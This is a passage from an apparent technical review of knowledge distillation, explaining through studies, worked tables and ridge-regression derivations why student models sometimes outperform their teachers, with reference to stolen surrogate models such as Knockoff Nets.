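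where *f* is a positive factor that depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would have reached by training on the text itself. The other constants are positive too. With more parameters and more tokens, the second part shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

As written, the formula can't predict a student that outperforms its teacher, because it always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss. The evidence that students can do so comes from individual runs. For teachers with up to 2.72 billion parameters, students larger than the teacher reached a lower loss when trained with enough compute.

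Busbridge and colleagues varied the student's training data from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens and found that this advantage was temporary. A larger student could overtake its teacher, but its loss rose again as the data grew, until it matched the teacher's. The researchers reason that a larger network can represent everything the smaller one computes, so with enough examples it copies the teacher completely, including its errors. They don't explain why it does better before that point. If the same holds for stolen models, a thief who sends too many queries could end up with a model no better than the original.

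Distillation also wasn't always the best way to train a student, even one that outperformed its teacher. With a modest number of tokens, students often did better when they learned from a teacher's probabilities than from the text alone. But with enough tokens or computing power, ordinary training on real text always produced a better student.

### Language models trained on their own text

Language models can also learn from text that they generate themselves. The student then sees only the chosen tokens, which are hard labels, but over billions of tokens it can learn much about the underlying probabilities from the tokens' frequencies.

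Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to train models when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on about 200 million tokens of web text, repeated many times, and then had it generate 10 billion tokens without any prompt. They trained new student models of the same size and architecture from scratch, either on the generated text alone or on an equal mix of generated and original text. Both kinds of student processed 6.7 billion tokens in total.

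| Model | Loss on held-out web text |
|---|---|
| Teacher, trained on real text | 3.71 |
| Student, half real and half generated text | 3.44 |
| Student, generated text only | 4.07 |

The student with real text in its training data clearly beat the teacher, and the student without it did much worse. Part of the lead comes from the teacher being weak. Kim and colleagues had chosen its settings for use in an ensemble, where it helps if each model overfits somewhat. Their best single model of this size, trained on real text with much stronger regularisation, reached 3.57. A student taught by a model trained with that improved recipe again reached 3.44. The fairer estimate of the gain is therefore 0.13, which is still far larger than the variation of about 0.008 between runs with different seeds.

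Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, trained a model only on its own answers to about 10,000 programming problems, one answer per problem. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but did not check whether the programs worked. On LiveCodeBench v6, a separate set of programming problems, the share that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved in a single attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The other five models they tried improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

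A language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities. To generate training data from the model, Zhang, Bai and colleagues changed the temperature and discarded the least probable tokens before each draw. Discarding those tokens amounts to assuming that they are usually mistakes, and training on the resulting data built that assumption into the model.

They argue that this helps because programs contain two kinds of position. After "if n ==", usually only one continuation is right, and any probability on other tokens risks a mistake. At the start of a function, several approaches may work, and the model benefits from keeping them open. A low temperature suppresses both mistakes and useful alternatives, while a high one allows more of both. Training on the altered samples can reduce the probability of unlikely tokens in the first kind of position and leave several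 good options in the second.

Two tests support this explanation. In the first, adjusting the original model's temperature without any training raised its score to 43.5% at best. In the second, the model was trained on answers sampled at a temperature of 2 with no tokens discarded. This raised its score to 48.1% even though about 62% of the answers contained no usable code, so the model can't have gained much from correct solutions.

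Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, found instead that training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions lowered its scores on two sets of coding problems. They then had the model generate eight solutions per problem and judge each one with three kinds of check, repeated five times. Only solutions that passed every time went into the training data. With this filter, the scores rose from 45.1% to 49.0% and from 37.5% to 41.9%. The model had no reference answers, but the filter added its ability to recognise bad solutions, which its raw output doesn't contain. The two studies used different problems, sampling settings and versions of the model, so it is unclear why unfiltered answers helped in one and hurt in the other.

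Other methods give the teacher extra context. In one called SDPO, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt also includes a successful solution and error messages from failed attempts. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing this material. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that SDPO's reported coding gains were measured on the same problems the model had trained on, with some test cases held back.

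The researchers repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 18.4 points on held-back test cases for its training problems but fell by 2.5 points on new problems. Two other models' scores on new problems fell by 0.5 and 9.9 points. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for writing programs that passed the tests, raised all three models' scores on new problems by between 2.6 and 4.9 points. So even when the teacher has extra information, the student can end up better only at problems it has already seen.

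### What the winning students had in common

Most of the students that outperformed their teachers had something besides the teacher's ordinary answers to new inputs, and several did worse than their teachers without it. Kim and colleagues' student needed real text, the language models in *Born-Again Neural Networks* needed the real next words, and Lee and Liang's coding model needed a filter. Zhang, Bai and colleagues' models had no such source of correct information, but they trained on deliberately altered output. Busbridge and colleagues' students learned from unaltered probabilities on new text, but only students larger than their teachers outperformed them.

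The born-again image classifiers are only an apparent exception, because they received the true labels indirectly. They were the same size as their teachers and trained only on the teachers' probabilities, but those probabilities were for the teachers' own training images. A teacher that misclassifies 17% of new photographs can still be right about nearly all of the images it trained on, so the student had few mistakes to copy.

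This probably also explains how a DenseNet-90-60 that learned from a much weaker Wide ResNet misclassified 18.49% of test images, while its teacher misclassified 25.32%. The same DenseNet had an error rate of 17.69% when trained on true labels, so learning from the teacher instead raised its error by only 0.8 percentage points.

The stolen Caltech256 classifier fits this pattern, since surrogates beat it only when their query sets included its own training images. But correct answers alone can only help a student match a network trained on true labels. The born-again DenseNets beat such networks by about one point with the same training schedule, so their teachers' probabilities must have contributed something that true labels lack. It is plausible that the victim's probabilities also helped on Caltech256, though the surrogate's lead there was larger, at 3.8 points.

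## How soft labels act as a regulariser

The born-again students got something from their teachers' probabilities that true labels lack, and researchers disagree about what it was. The smoothing account is that soft labels keep the student from becoming overconfident. The variance account is that they are less noisy than true labels. The resemblance account, which goes back to Hinton and colleagues, is that they show which classes look alike. All three could be partly right, but they imply different results for stolen models, especially when the victim gives nearly all the probability to one class or returns only class names.

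### How a soft label limits confidence

Training changes a classifier's logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Let $z_k$ be the student's logit for class *k*, $q_k$ its probability and $p_k$ the target. At a temperature of 1, $\log q_k = z_k - \log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$. The targets sum to 1, so the cross-entropy becomes

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k z_k + \log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is $-p_k$. The derivative of the second is $\exp(z_k)/\sum_j \exp(z_j)$, which is just $q_k$. Therefore

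$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k$$

Each training step moves the logits against the gradient, so a logit rises when the student's probability for that class is below the target and falls when it is above.

With the classes cat, fox and dog, a photograph of a cat could have the hard label (1, 0, 0) or the soft label (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The table gives the gradients each label produces for a student at three levels of confidence.

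| Student's probabilities | Gradients with the hard label | Gradients with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.30, 0.22, 0.08 |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | −0.10, 0.08, 0.02 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.99, 0.008, 0.002 | −0.01, 0.008, 0.002 | 0.09, −0.072, −0.018 |

With the hard label, the gradient for "cat" is negative in every row, so training always pushes the student to be more certain. The gradient would reach zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which requires an infinite gap between the logits. With the soft label, it reaches zero when the cat logit is 2.4 above the fox logit (the logarithm of 0.90/0.08) and 3.8 above the dog logit. If the student overshoots, as in the last row, training lowers its confidence.

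The limit matters most for odd or mislabelled images, where a network can become certain only by relying on accidental details such as the red sofa. If someone has labelled the cat photograph "dog", and the student trains on an equal mixture of that label and the teacher's probabilities, its target is 0.45 cat, 0.04 fox and 0.51 dog. Training then pushes it much less strongly to memorise the mistake. *Enhancing Automatic Chord Recognition via Pseudo-Labeling and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) makes this argument for music, where annotators often disagree about which chord is playing. Mixing in the teacher's probabilities works only if the teacher hasn't memorised the same wrong label.

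### Smoothing that varies by example

Label smoothing limits confidence without a teacher. It mixes the true label *y* with equal probabilities for all *K* classes:

$$p_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With three classes and α = 0.15, every cat photograph gets the label (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). This limits confidence in "cat" to 0.90, the same as the teacher's label, but it gives foxes and dogs the same probability and doesn't distinguish a clear photograph from a blurred one.

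Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* that distillation has the same form as label smoothing. When a student trains on true labels $y_k$ and a teacher's probabilities $p_k$ at a temperature of 1, the two losses add up to the cross-entropy with a single mixed label, $(1-\alpha)y_k + \alpha p_k$. The only difference is that label smoothing uses equal probabilities for every class in place of the teacher's. They therefore called distillation a learned form of label smoothing.

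If a student model benefits mainly from the softness of the labels, a bad teacher should help it nearly as much as a good one. Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 15.48% accuracy with a single pass over CIFAR-100, then used it to teach MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. MobileNetV2 scored 68.38% with true labels alone and 70.65% with help from this teacher. A fully trained ResNet-18 raised it to 71.05%, so the bad teacher provided about 85% of the gain. A weaker network could also improve a stronger one, with ResNet-18 rising from 75.87% to 77.28% when MobileNetV2 was its teacher.

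A teacher that is right 15% of the time on 100 classes is still far better than chance, and it may have learned that cats look more like foxes than like lorries. Yuan and colleagues' "virtual teacher" avoids this problem by using a fixed formula instead of a network. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other classes, so it contains no information about which classes resemble each other. They then soften both this label and the student's probabilities with a temperature of at least 20. At 20, with 100 classes, the correct class keeps only about 1.6% and each of the others gets about 1%. Because the student's probabilities are softened in the same way, matching this target doesn't make the student that unsure in use. To match it exactly, the student's logit for the correct class must be 9.2 above all the others, which gives a probability of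 0.99 at the usual temperature of 1.

| Network | True labels | Label smoothing | Virtual teacher | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 69.32% | 70.88% | 71.05% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34% | 70.83% | 72.09% | 72.05% |
| ResNet-18 | 75.87% | 77.26% | 77.36% | 77.19% |

On CIFAR-100, the virtual teacher did about as well as a real one. It also did better than label smoothing, though tuning may explain part of the difference, since Yuan and colleagues chose the virtual teacher's temperature and weight separately for each network.

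These results apply only partly to model theft. Yuan and colleagues trained all their students on true labels as well as the teacher's outputs, so the students learned the correct class from the labels and got the softness from the teacher. A surrogate has to get both from the victim. If it trained only on the answers of a classifier with 15% accuracy, it would learn to give wrong answers most of the time.

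Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) argued in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* that the amount of smoothing should differ between images. They treat the teacher's probabilities as a prior, which acts like imaginary labels added to the real one. If the cat photograph has one real label, "cat", and the teacher's answer counts as two more, the best estimate is (1 + 2 × 0.90)/3 = 0.93 for cat, 0.05 for fox and 0.01 for dog. A blurred photograph would get a less certain prior. A surrogate has no real labels, so its estimate is the victim's answer.

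To test the idea, Zhang and Sabuncu distilled a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 for ten generations at a temperature of 1. As accuracy rose, the teachers became less certain on average, and their confidence varied more from image to image. The researchers then went back to a single teacher and raised the temperature of its labels. A single student trained this way gained much more accuracy than the best of the ten generations. Accuracy stopped improving at a temperature of about 2.5, where the variation between images also stopped growing, although the average uncertainty kept rising. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that softer labels help up to a point, and that repeated self-distillation is a slow way to get them.

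They also compared self-distillation with label smoothing, choosing the temperature so that the true class had an average target of 0.85 in both. Self-distillation did better in every test, with two architectures on each of three datasets. Another method, Beta smoothing, gave more smoothing to the images the network was least sure about but gave all the wrong classes equal targets. It beat ordinary label smoothing in all but one test. Varying the smoothing between images therefore seems to help, even when the targets carry no information about which wrong classes an image resembles.

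More recent work is divided. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. In their main experiments, teacher and student had the same architecture and starting weights, and the temperature was 1. As a control, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes, which amounts to label smoothing. The control often improved accuracy and loss the most. They concluded that distillation often regularises the student more than it transfers knowledge. When students did become more like their teachers, they disproportionately copied the teachers' mistakes.

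This seems to contradict Zhang and Sabuncu, who found self-distillation better than label smoothing every time. The difference is probably due to temperature, which Zhang and Sabuncu adjusted until both kinds of label were equally soft on average. At a temperature of 1, a well-trained teacher's labels are probably much harder than the control's, so the control may have done better because it regularised more.

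*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) disputes the smoothing account for language models. It reports that distillation from a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher helped most with tokens that were hard to predict. Label smoothing should help most with tokens that are easy to predict, because in the paper's formula its benefit grows with the gap between the uncertainty about the next token and the highest possible uncertainty, which is log *V* for a vocabulary of *V* tokens. The paper concludes that distillation is not a form of regularisation. But it calculated the pattern for label smoothing rather than measuring it, and the formula covers only smoothing that is the same for every example. Zhang and Sabuncu's version would soften hard examples more, which is closer to what the paper found for distillation.

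### Soft labels as less noisy targets

Some inputs have no certain answer. If 70% of people would call a blurred photograph a cat and 30% a dog, the ideal label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. A dataset normally stores one person's answer, so the label for cat is either 0 or 1, and it would equal 0.7 only when averaged over many people.

The variance of such a label is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the mean of *n* independent labels has an expected squared error of 0.21/*n*. Suppose a victim always gives this photograph a probability of 0.65. This estimate is biased but has no variance, so its squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025.

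| Number of labels, *n* | Squared error of their mean | Squared error of the victim's 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.0025 |
| 84 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.00021 | 0.0025 |

The victim's answer is better than *n* hard labels until *n* reaches 84, where the two tie. Beyond that, the hard labels are better because their error keeps shrinking as *n* grows, while the victim's stays the same. Few datasets have 84 labels for one photograph, but a network also learns from similar images, so *n* is roughly the number of similar examples it can combine.

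Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, generalised this argument. Training minimises the average loss on *N* examples as a stand-in for the expected loss on all possible inputs. If $\ell$ is the loss on a random example, the variance of the average with hard labels is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

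The first part comes from which inputs *x* happen to be in the dataset, and the second from which labels those inputs happened to get. A teacher that gives the true class probabilities removes the second part. If every input has only one possible label, the second part is already zero, so such a teacher has no advantage.

Real teachers only estimate the true probabilities $p^*(x)$. For a teacher that answers $p(x)$, Menon and colleagues bounded the gap between the student's average loss on the teacher's labels, $\tilde{R}$, and its expected loss, $R$:

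$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{R}-R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[p(x)\cdot \boldsymbol{\ell}(x)\big] + c\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x)-p^*(x)\rVert\big)^2$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\ell}(x)$ lists the loss for each possible label, and *c* is a constant. The first term shrinks with more data. The second term comes from the teacher's errors and stays the same, like the 0.0025 in the example. Soft labels should therefore help most when data is scarce.

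Several results suggest that soft labels help most when training data is scarce. Menon and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on artificial data and found that the true probabilities gave it a clear advantage with few examples and a smaller one with many. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation helps less on small datasets when the teacher's hard labels replace its soft ones. Shafran and colleagues found that a victim's probabilities helped somewhat with 5% of the victim's training data but not with larger shares.

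*Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) trained a network on small sets of synthetic images. Soft labels from a half-trained teacher worked better than those from a fully trained one with one image per class, but worse with 10 or 50. This is consistent with the benefit of softer labels outweighing some added bias when there is little data.

Noisy labels also disturb individual training steps. If the student already gives the blurred photograph the correct 0.7 probability of being a cat, a "cat" label gives its cat logit a gradient of −0.3 and a "dog" label gives it 0.7. These gradients average to zero, but each step moves the student away from the right answer, and the gradient's variance is again 0.21. A soft label of 0.7 gives a gradient of zero every time.

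In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) proved a general version of this for stochastic gradient descent, which trains on a random sample of examples at each step. Their proofs assume that the student can represent the true probabilities and that its loss has a fairly simple shape. They also showed that the advantage of soft labels shrinks as the teacher's estimates get worse, until hard labels are just as good.

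Bayesian teachers account for uncertainty about their own parameters and usually give more realistic probabilities. In experiments, their students were up to 4.27% more accurate than students of ordinary teachers, and their training was up to 30% less noisy. This is good evidence that the quality of the probabilities matters, but it doesn't show that lower variance is the only reason the students did better.

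*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out a gap in the variance account, which shows that soft labels give a steadier estimate of the expected loss, but not why minimising that estimate should make the student more accurate. Menon and colleagues do link lower variance to a better guarantee on the student's loss, but they acknowledge that their bound for imperfect teachers may be loose, and a tighter upper bound on error doesn't prove that the error is lower. A review, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), still presents the account as one of the main statistical explanations of distillation.

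Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, studied the same trade-off image by image. They split the student's error into bias and variance, and assumed from earlier experiments that distillation lowers the variance. They looked for "regularisation samples", the images on which the variance-reducing part of the gradient outweighs the part that fits the true label. At a temperature of 1, these are the images on which the student is already more confident in the true class than the teacher is, as in the last row of the gradient table.

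In the main test, a small network learned to classify CIFAR-100 images from their true labels and from a larger teacher's soft labels, produced at a temperature of 4. The test measured the small network's accuracy when the teacher's labels were used for only some of the images.

| Images with the teacher's labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.26% |
| Regularisation samples only | 73.86% |
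| All other images | 74.59% |
| All images | 74.92% |

Soft labels helped on the regularisation samples, but they helped more on the rest, where the student was still catching up with the teacher. Reducing the student's overconfidence therefore explains only part of the gain. Giving the regularisation samples less weight, without removing them, raised accuracy further, to 75.78%.

### Which classes resemble each other

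Zhou and colleagues also tried to isolate the information about which classes resemble each other. They removed the teacher's influence on the logit of the correct class and kept its influence on the others. The student then scored 73.51%, only 0.25 points more than when it was trained on true labels, while training on the full soft labels gained 1.66 points.

In the born-again experiments, by contrast, shuffling the probabilities of the wrong classes removed about three-fifths of the gain. The two results are compatible if resemblance helps mainly in combination with confidence. Furlanello and colleagues kept the teacher's confidence and scrambled the resemblances, whereas Zhou and colleagues did roughly the reverse. A student may gain little from learning that a picture resembles a fox unless it also learns how slight the resemblance is. The experiments also used different networks and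 temperatures, so this is only one possible explanation.

Information about what an image resembles helps only if it is specific to that image. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) describes an attempt to save space by storing one average soft label for each class. Every cat image got the same soft label, which recorded how much cats in general resemble foxes and dogs. This worked no better than hard labels. Random soft labels drawn from a distribution fitted to each class didn't work any better either. They varied between images but had no connection to what was in them. Zhang and Sabuncu's Beta smoothing, which did help, varied the labels according to the network's confidence in each image.

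The strongest evidence that soft labels do more than smooth the targets comes from teachers trained with label smoothing. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton reported in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) that label smoothing can make a teacher more accurate but its students worse. Zhou and colleagues also found that smoothing raised their teacher's accuracy from 75.61% to 76.55% but lowered its student's from 75.10% to 74.46% at a temperature of 6. If softness were all that mattered, a smoothed teacher should be at least as useful as an unsmoothed one.

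According to the resemblance account, label smoothing makes a model a worse teacher by training it to treat all wrong classes alike. But the variance account can explain the result equally well, since equal probabilities for the wrong classes are a poor estimate of the true ones. The two accounts are hard to separate in general, because if a photograph could easily be a fox, a good estimate of its class probabilities must also show that it resembles one.

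Soft labels can also carry information unrelated to the task. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a teacher memorised data with no pattern to learn. A student of equal capacity then trained on the teacher's soft labels for some of the examples and correctly labelled some of the others. Regularisation can't explain this, because there was no general rule for the student to find. The probabilities must have carried information about the teacher itself. Such information should raise a stolen model's fidelity, but it gives no reason to expect the surrogate to be more accurate than the victim.

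### Overconfident victims

A neural network's probabilities are often too extreme. In the example with the blurred photograph, a victim that outputs 0.99 instead of 0.65 has a squared error of 0.29² = 0.084, and the mean of just three hard labels has a lower expected squared error. The victim's top class is the same in both cases, so measuring its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

Menon and colleagues took a teacher that gave the true class probabilities and distorted them while leaving its top class unchanged. The teacher's accuracy stayed the same, but students did best with the undistorted probabilities. On CIFAR-100, they trained teachers between 8 and 56 layers deep and used each to teach an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probability estimates got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

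Raising the temperature can partly correct a teacher's overconfidence. With a 32-layer teacher and a 14-layer student, the teacher's probabilities were most accurate at a temperature of 2, and the student performed best at 3. So a surrogate trained at a temperature of 1, as in Knockoff Nets, probably learns less from its victim's answers than it could.

The problem is worst on the victim's own training images. Menon and colleagues assume for their bound that teacher and student learn from separate samples, but the Caltech256 surrogate was trained on the same images as its victim. Suppose the blurred photograph was in the victim's training set with the label "dog". A victim that has memorised it might return 0.99 for dog and 0.01 for cat. The squared error for "cat" is then 0.69² = 0.48, compared with 0.49 for the original hard label. The soft label is almost as noisy as the hard one, so the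 variance account predicts almost no benefit.

The soft labels would also provide little smoothing. With Caltech256's 256 classes, giving the correct class a probability of 0.99 corresponds to label smoothing with α of about 0.01, whereas Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 on ImageNet, and Zhang and Sabuncu used 0.15. The virtual teacher also gives the correct class 0.99 before softening, and it needed a temperature of 20 or more to be useful. The explanation based on resemblance between classes is slightly more plausible, because even tiny probabilities preserve the ranking of the wrong classes, but at a temperature of 1 those probabilities barely affect the gradient.

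But memorisation need not be complete, because the born-again DenseNets gained from labels of the same kind. The Caltech256 victim is public, so researchers could measure its average confidence on its training images and repeat the theft at a temperature of 2 or 3. If soft labels produced the copy's lead, softer ones should increase it, up to a point.

Diabetic5 is a rough test of the same idea. Orekondy and colleagues noted that this victim gave confident predictions for all images, and they used this to explain why their adaptive method did poorly there. On all three accounts, such a victim's labels should be poor regularisers, and the surrogate did score lower than the victim. But the lower score could also be due to chance or the missing weights for rare grades, so it is weak evidence.

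### When the victim returns only class names

If the service returns only hard labels, the smoothing account predicts no gain from the victim's answers themselves. The attacker can still soften those labels with label smoothing or the virtual teacher, since both need only a class name for each image. The victim's owner could do the same with the true labels, so a surrogate that outperforms the victim this way does so because of the training method rather than anything special in the victim's answers.

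The resemblance account also predicts no gain when the victim returns only a class name, and here the attacker can't recover the missing information. The name "cat" doesn't show whether a particular photograph looks like a fox. A large query set might reveal which classes the victim tends to confuse, but the results for average labels in *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* suggest that this general knowledge helps little.

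Hard labels are more likely to help under the variance account. The answer "cat" is a poor estimate of a 0.7 probability, with a squared error of 0.09. But accuracy depends only on the top class, and a victim that gives the blurred photograph a 0.65 probability of being a cat will always answer "cat", which is the best guess. A human annotator would answer "dog" 30% of the time. The victim's hard labels can therefore be cleaner than the original ones if it has learned the general pattern and not memorised the image. This could help a surrogate trained on new images, for which the victim has no memorised labels. It would not help on the victim's own training images if the victim has memorised them, because its hard labels would repeat the original labels, including any mistakes. If a surrogate trained on those labels still beats its victim, as some hard-label surrogates have, something else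 in its training must be the cause.

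## How retraining on a model's own predictions shrinks its fit

A student can end up more regularised than its teacher even when there are no class probabilities to soften, as in regression, where the model predicts a number such as a price. A regularised model's predictions leave out some of the detail in its training data. A student that trains on those predictions, with the same regularisation, leaves out more. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett proved in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* that each round of retraining removes most from the parts of the fit that the data support least. A few rounds can therefore reduce overfitting, but further rounds lead to underfitting.

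### Shrinkage in ridge regression

The effect is easiest to see in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Given inputs *X* and answers *y*, it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

$$\lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not the weight on true labels that it stood for in the distillation loss.

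Suppose the model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Big houses usually have more rooms, so the data show clearly how the price changes when both rise together. They show much less about houses with many rooms for their area. Any dataset divides into uncorrelated directions like these two, each with a strength *d*, the sum of the squared inputs along that direction.

Let $\hat b$ be the coefficient that ordinary regression, with no penalty, would give in one direction. The part of the ridge loss that depends on the coefficient *b* is

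$$d\,(b-\hat b)^2 + \lambda b^2$$

Its derivative is $2d(b-\hat b) + 2\lambda b$, and setting this to zero gives the teacher's coefficient:

$$b_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{d}{d+\lambda}\,\hat b$$

The student trains on the same inputs with the teacher's predictions as its answers. Those predictions are an exact linear function of the inputs, so ordinary regression on them would simply return the teacher's coefficients. The teacher's coefficient therefore takes the place of $\hat b$, and the penalty shrinks it again:

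$$b_{\text{student}} = \frac{d}{d+\lambda}\,b_{\text{teacher}} = \left(\frac{d}{d+\lambda}\right)^2 \hat b$$

The multiplier *d*/(*d* + λ) is close to 1 in strong directions and close to 0 in weak ones. This shrinkage can help because the estimates are noisiest in weak directions. If the noise in each answer has variance γ², the variance of $\hat b$ is γ²/*d*. With λ = 0 the multiplier is 1 everywhere, so the student equals the teacher.

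### A worked example

In a simple example, two directions have strengths 9 and 1, and the penalty is λ = 1. The true coefficients are 1 and 0, but ordinary regression gives 1 and 0.4, so the 0.4 is entirely noise. The multipliers are 0.9 and 0.5.

| Model | Strong direction | Weak direction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty | 1 | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| Teacher, λ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
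| Student | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| Third generation | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.076 |
| Retuned teacher, λ = 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.046 |

The student outperforms the teacher because retraining removes more noise from the weak direction than signal from the strong one. By the third generation, little noise is left, and the loss of signal in the strong direction outweighs the benefit of removing it.

In this example, the student has a lower error than the teacher only because the teacher's owner chose too weak a penalty. The last row shows that with the best penalty, about 1.4, the teacher's error would have been 0.0459, slightly lower than the student's 0.0461.

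The squared error in the table measures prediction error on new inputs that vary equally in both directions. If new inputs vary like the training inputs, mistakes in the strong direction count nine times as much, and the errors become 0.13 for the teacher and 0.33 for the student. By that measure, a penalty of 1 was already too strong for the teacher, and applying it again to train the student increases the error.

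### Many rounds

Mobahi and colleagues did not fix the penalty. They fixed a training error ε that every model in the chain had to reach, much as an engineer might train until the loss falls to a target. Each generation's predictions are smaller than the last, so the same tolerance allows a stronger penalty each time. Eventually the predictions are so small that a model can meet the target by answering zero to everything, and the fit collapses. For *K* training examples, they proved that this can't happen before

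$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\lVert y\rVert}{\sqrt{K\varepsilon}} - 1\right)$$

rounds, where κ is the strongest direction's strength divided by the weakest's. With strengths 9 and 1, answers of typical size 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula guarantees (10 − 1)/9 = 1 round. The true number may be higher.

The proof also covers curves and other non-linear functions, provided the model builds them from a fixed set of basis functions. These basis functions take the place of the directions, and repeated distillation leaves fewer and fewer of them with any real influence. A model that reproduces its training answers exactly is again the exception, because its student trains on the same answers and nothing changes.

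To test whether neural networks behave the same way, Mobahi and colleagues ran chains of more than ten retraining rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, repeating each chain ten times. Over the rounds, accuracy on the original training labels fell, while test accuracy rose at first and then declined. They saw the same pattern with cross-entropy loss, although their theory assumes squared error. The pattern also fits the born-again networks, whose gains stopped after a few generations.

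### How a student corrects wrong labels

Shrinkage should help most when the training labels contain many mistakes. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, confirmed this for ridge regression by separating the student's error into variance, which comes from label noise, and bias, which comes from shrinking the true coefficients. In the example above, distillation cuts the variance in the weak direction to a quarter of the teacher's but nearly doubles the bias in the strong direction, from 0.10 to 0.19. Noisier labels increase the variance but not the bias, so distillation helps more as label noise grows.

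In classification, a student can also overturn individual wrong labels. Suppose 40% of the cat photographs in a training set are labelled "dog", and a regularised model's probability of "cat" for each cat photograph is one third of that photograph's label (1 for cat, 0 for dog) plus two thirds of the average label for all the cat photographs, which is 0.6.

| Cat photographs | Original label | Teacher | Student |
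|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cat" | 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Labelled "dog" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The teacher still classifies the mislabelled cats as dogs, but narrowly, with a cat score of 0.40. The student trains on that score instead of the original label of 0, and averaging with the other cats raises its own score for them above one half. The same averaging makes the student less confident about the cats that were labelled correctly.

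Das and Sanghavi proved a version of this for logistic regression with two classes, where the student trains only on the teacher's probabilities, as a thief would. For one setting of the penalty, they showed that if between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are wrong, the student classifies everything correctly while the teacher repeats every wrong label. If far fewer labels are wrong, the teacher makes no mistakes, and if far more are wrong, the student can't correct the teacher's mistakes.

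The proof assumes that the training set covers the whole population, so it measures accuracy on examples whose wrong labels the teacher has seen. A new photograph of a cat has no training label for the teacher to memorise. In the simplified example, the teacher would give it the average, 0.6, and classify it correctly without distillation. The theorem therefore explains how a student stops repeating memorised mistakes, but it explains little about accuracy on new photographs.

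Das and Sanghavi did measure accuracy on new photographs in their experiments. They froze a ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only a final layer, first on randomly corrupted labels to produce the teacher, then on the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1 to produce the student. The table gives the student's lead over the teacher in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over three runs.

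| Wrong labels added | Caltech256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | +2.51 | +0.63 | +0.10 |
| 30% | +6.14 | +1.34 | +0.47 |
| 50% | +8.54 | +2.11 | +1.12 |

On CIFAR-100 with 50% of the labels wrong, the lead was larger, at 4.19 points, when the wrong labels came from similar classes, such as one kind of fish labeled as another.

The Caltech256 column is comparable to the stolen classifier in *Knockoff Nets*, which used the same architecture, pre-training and collection of photographs. With no added noise, that classifier beat its victim by 3.8 points, while Das and Sanghavi's student had no lead over its teacher. To get a 3.8-point lead from noise alone, Das and Sanghavi would have had to corrupt between 10% and 30% of the labels. The comparison isn't exact, because a final layer on a frozen network has much less capacity to memorise wrong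 labels than a whole network. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a student on this task gains just by learning from its teacher's probabilities.

### Mixing the true labels back in

Let ξ be the weight on the teacher's predictions in the student's training, and 1 − ξ the weight on the true labels. If the teacher's multiplier in some direction is *a* = *d*/(*d* + λ), the student's becomes

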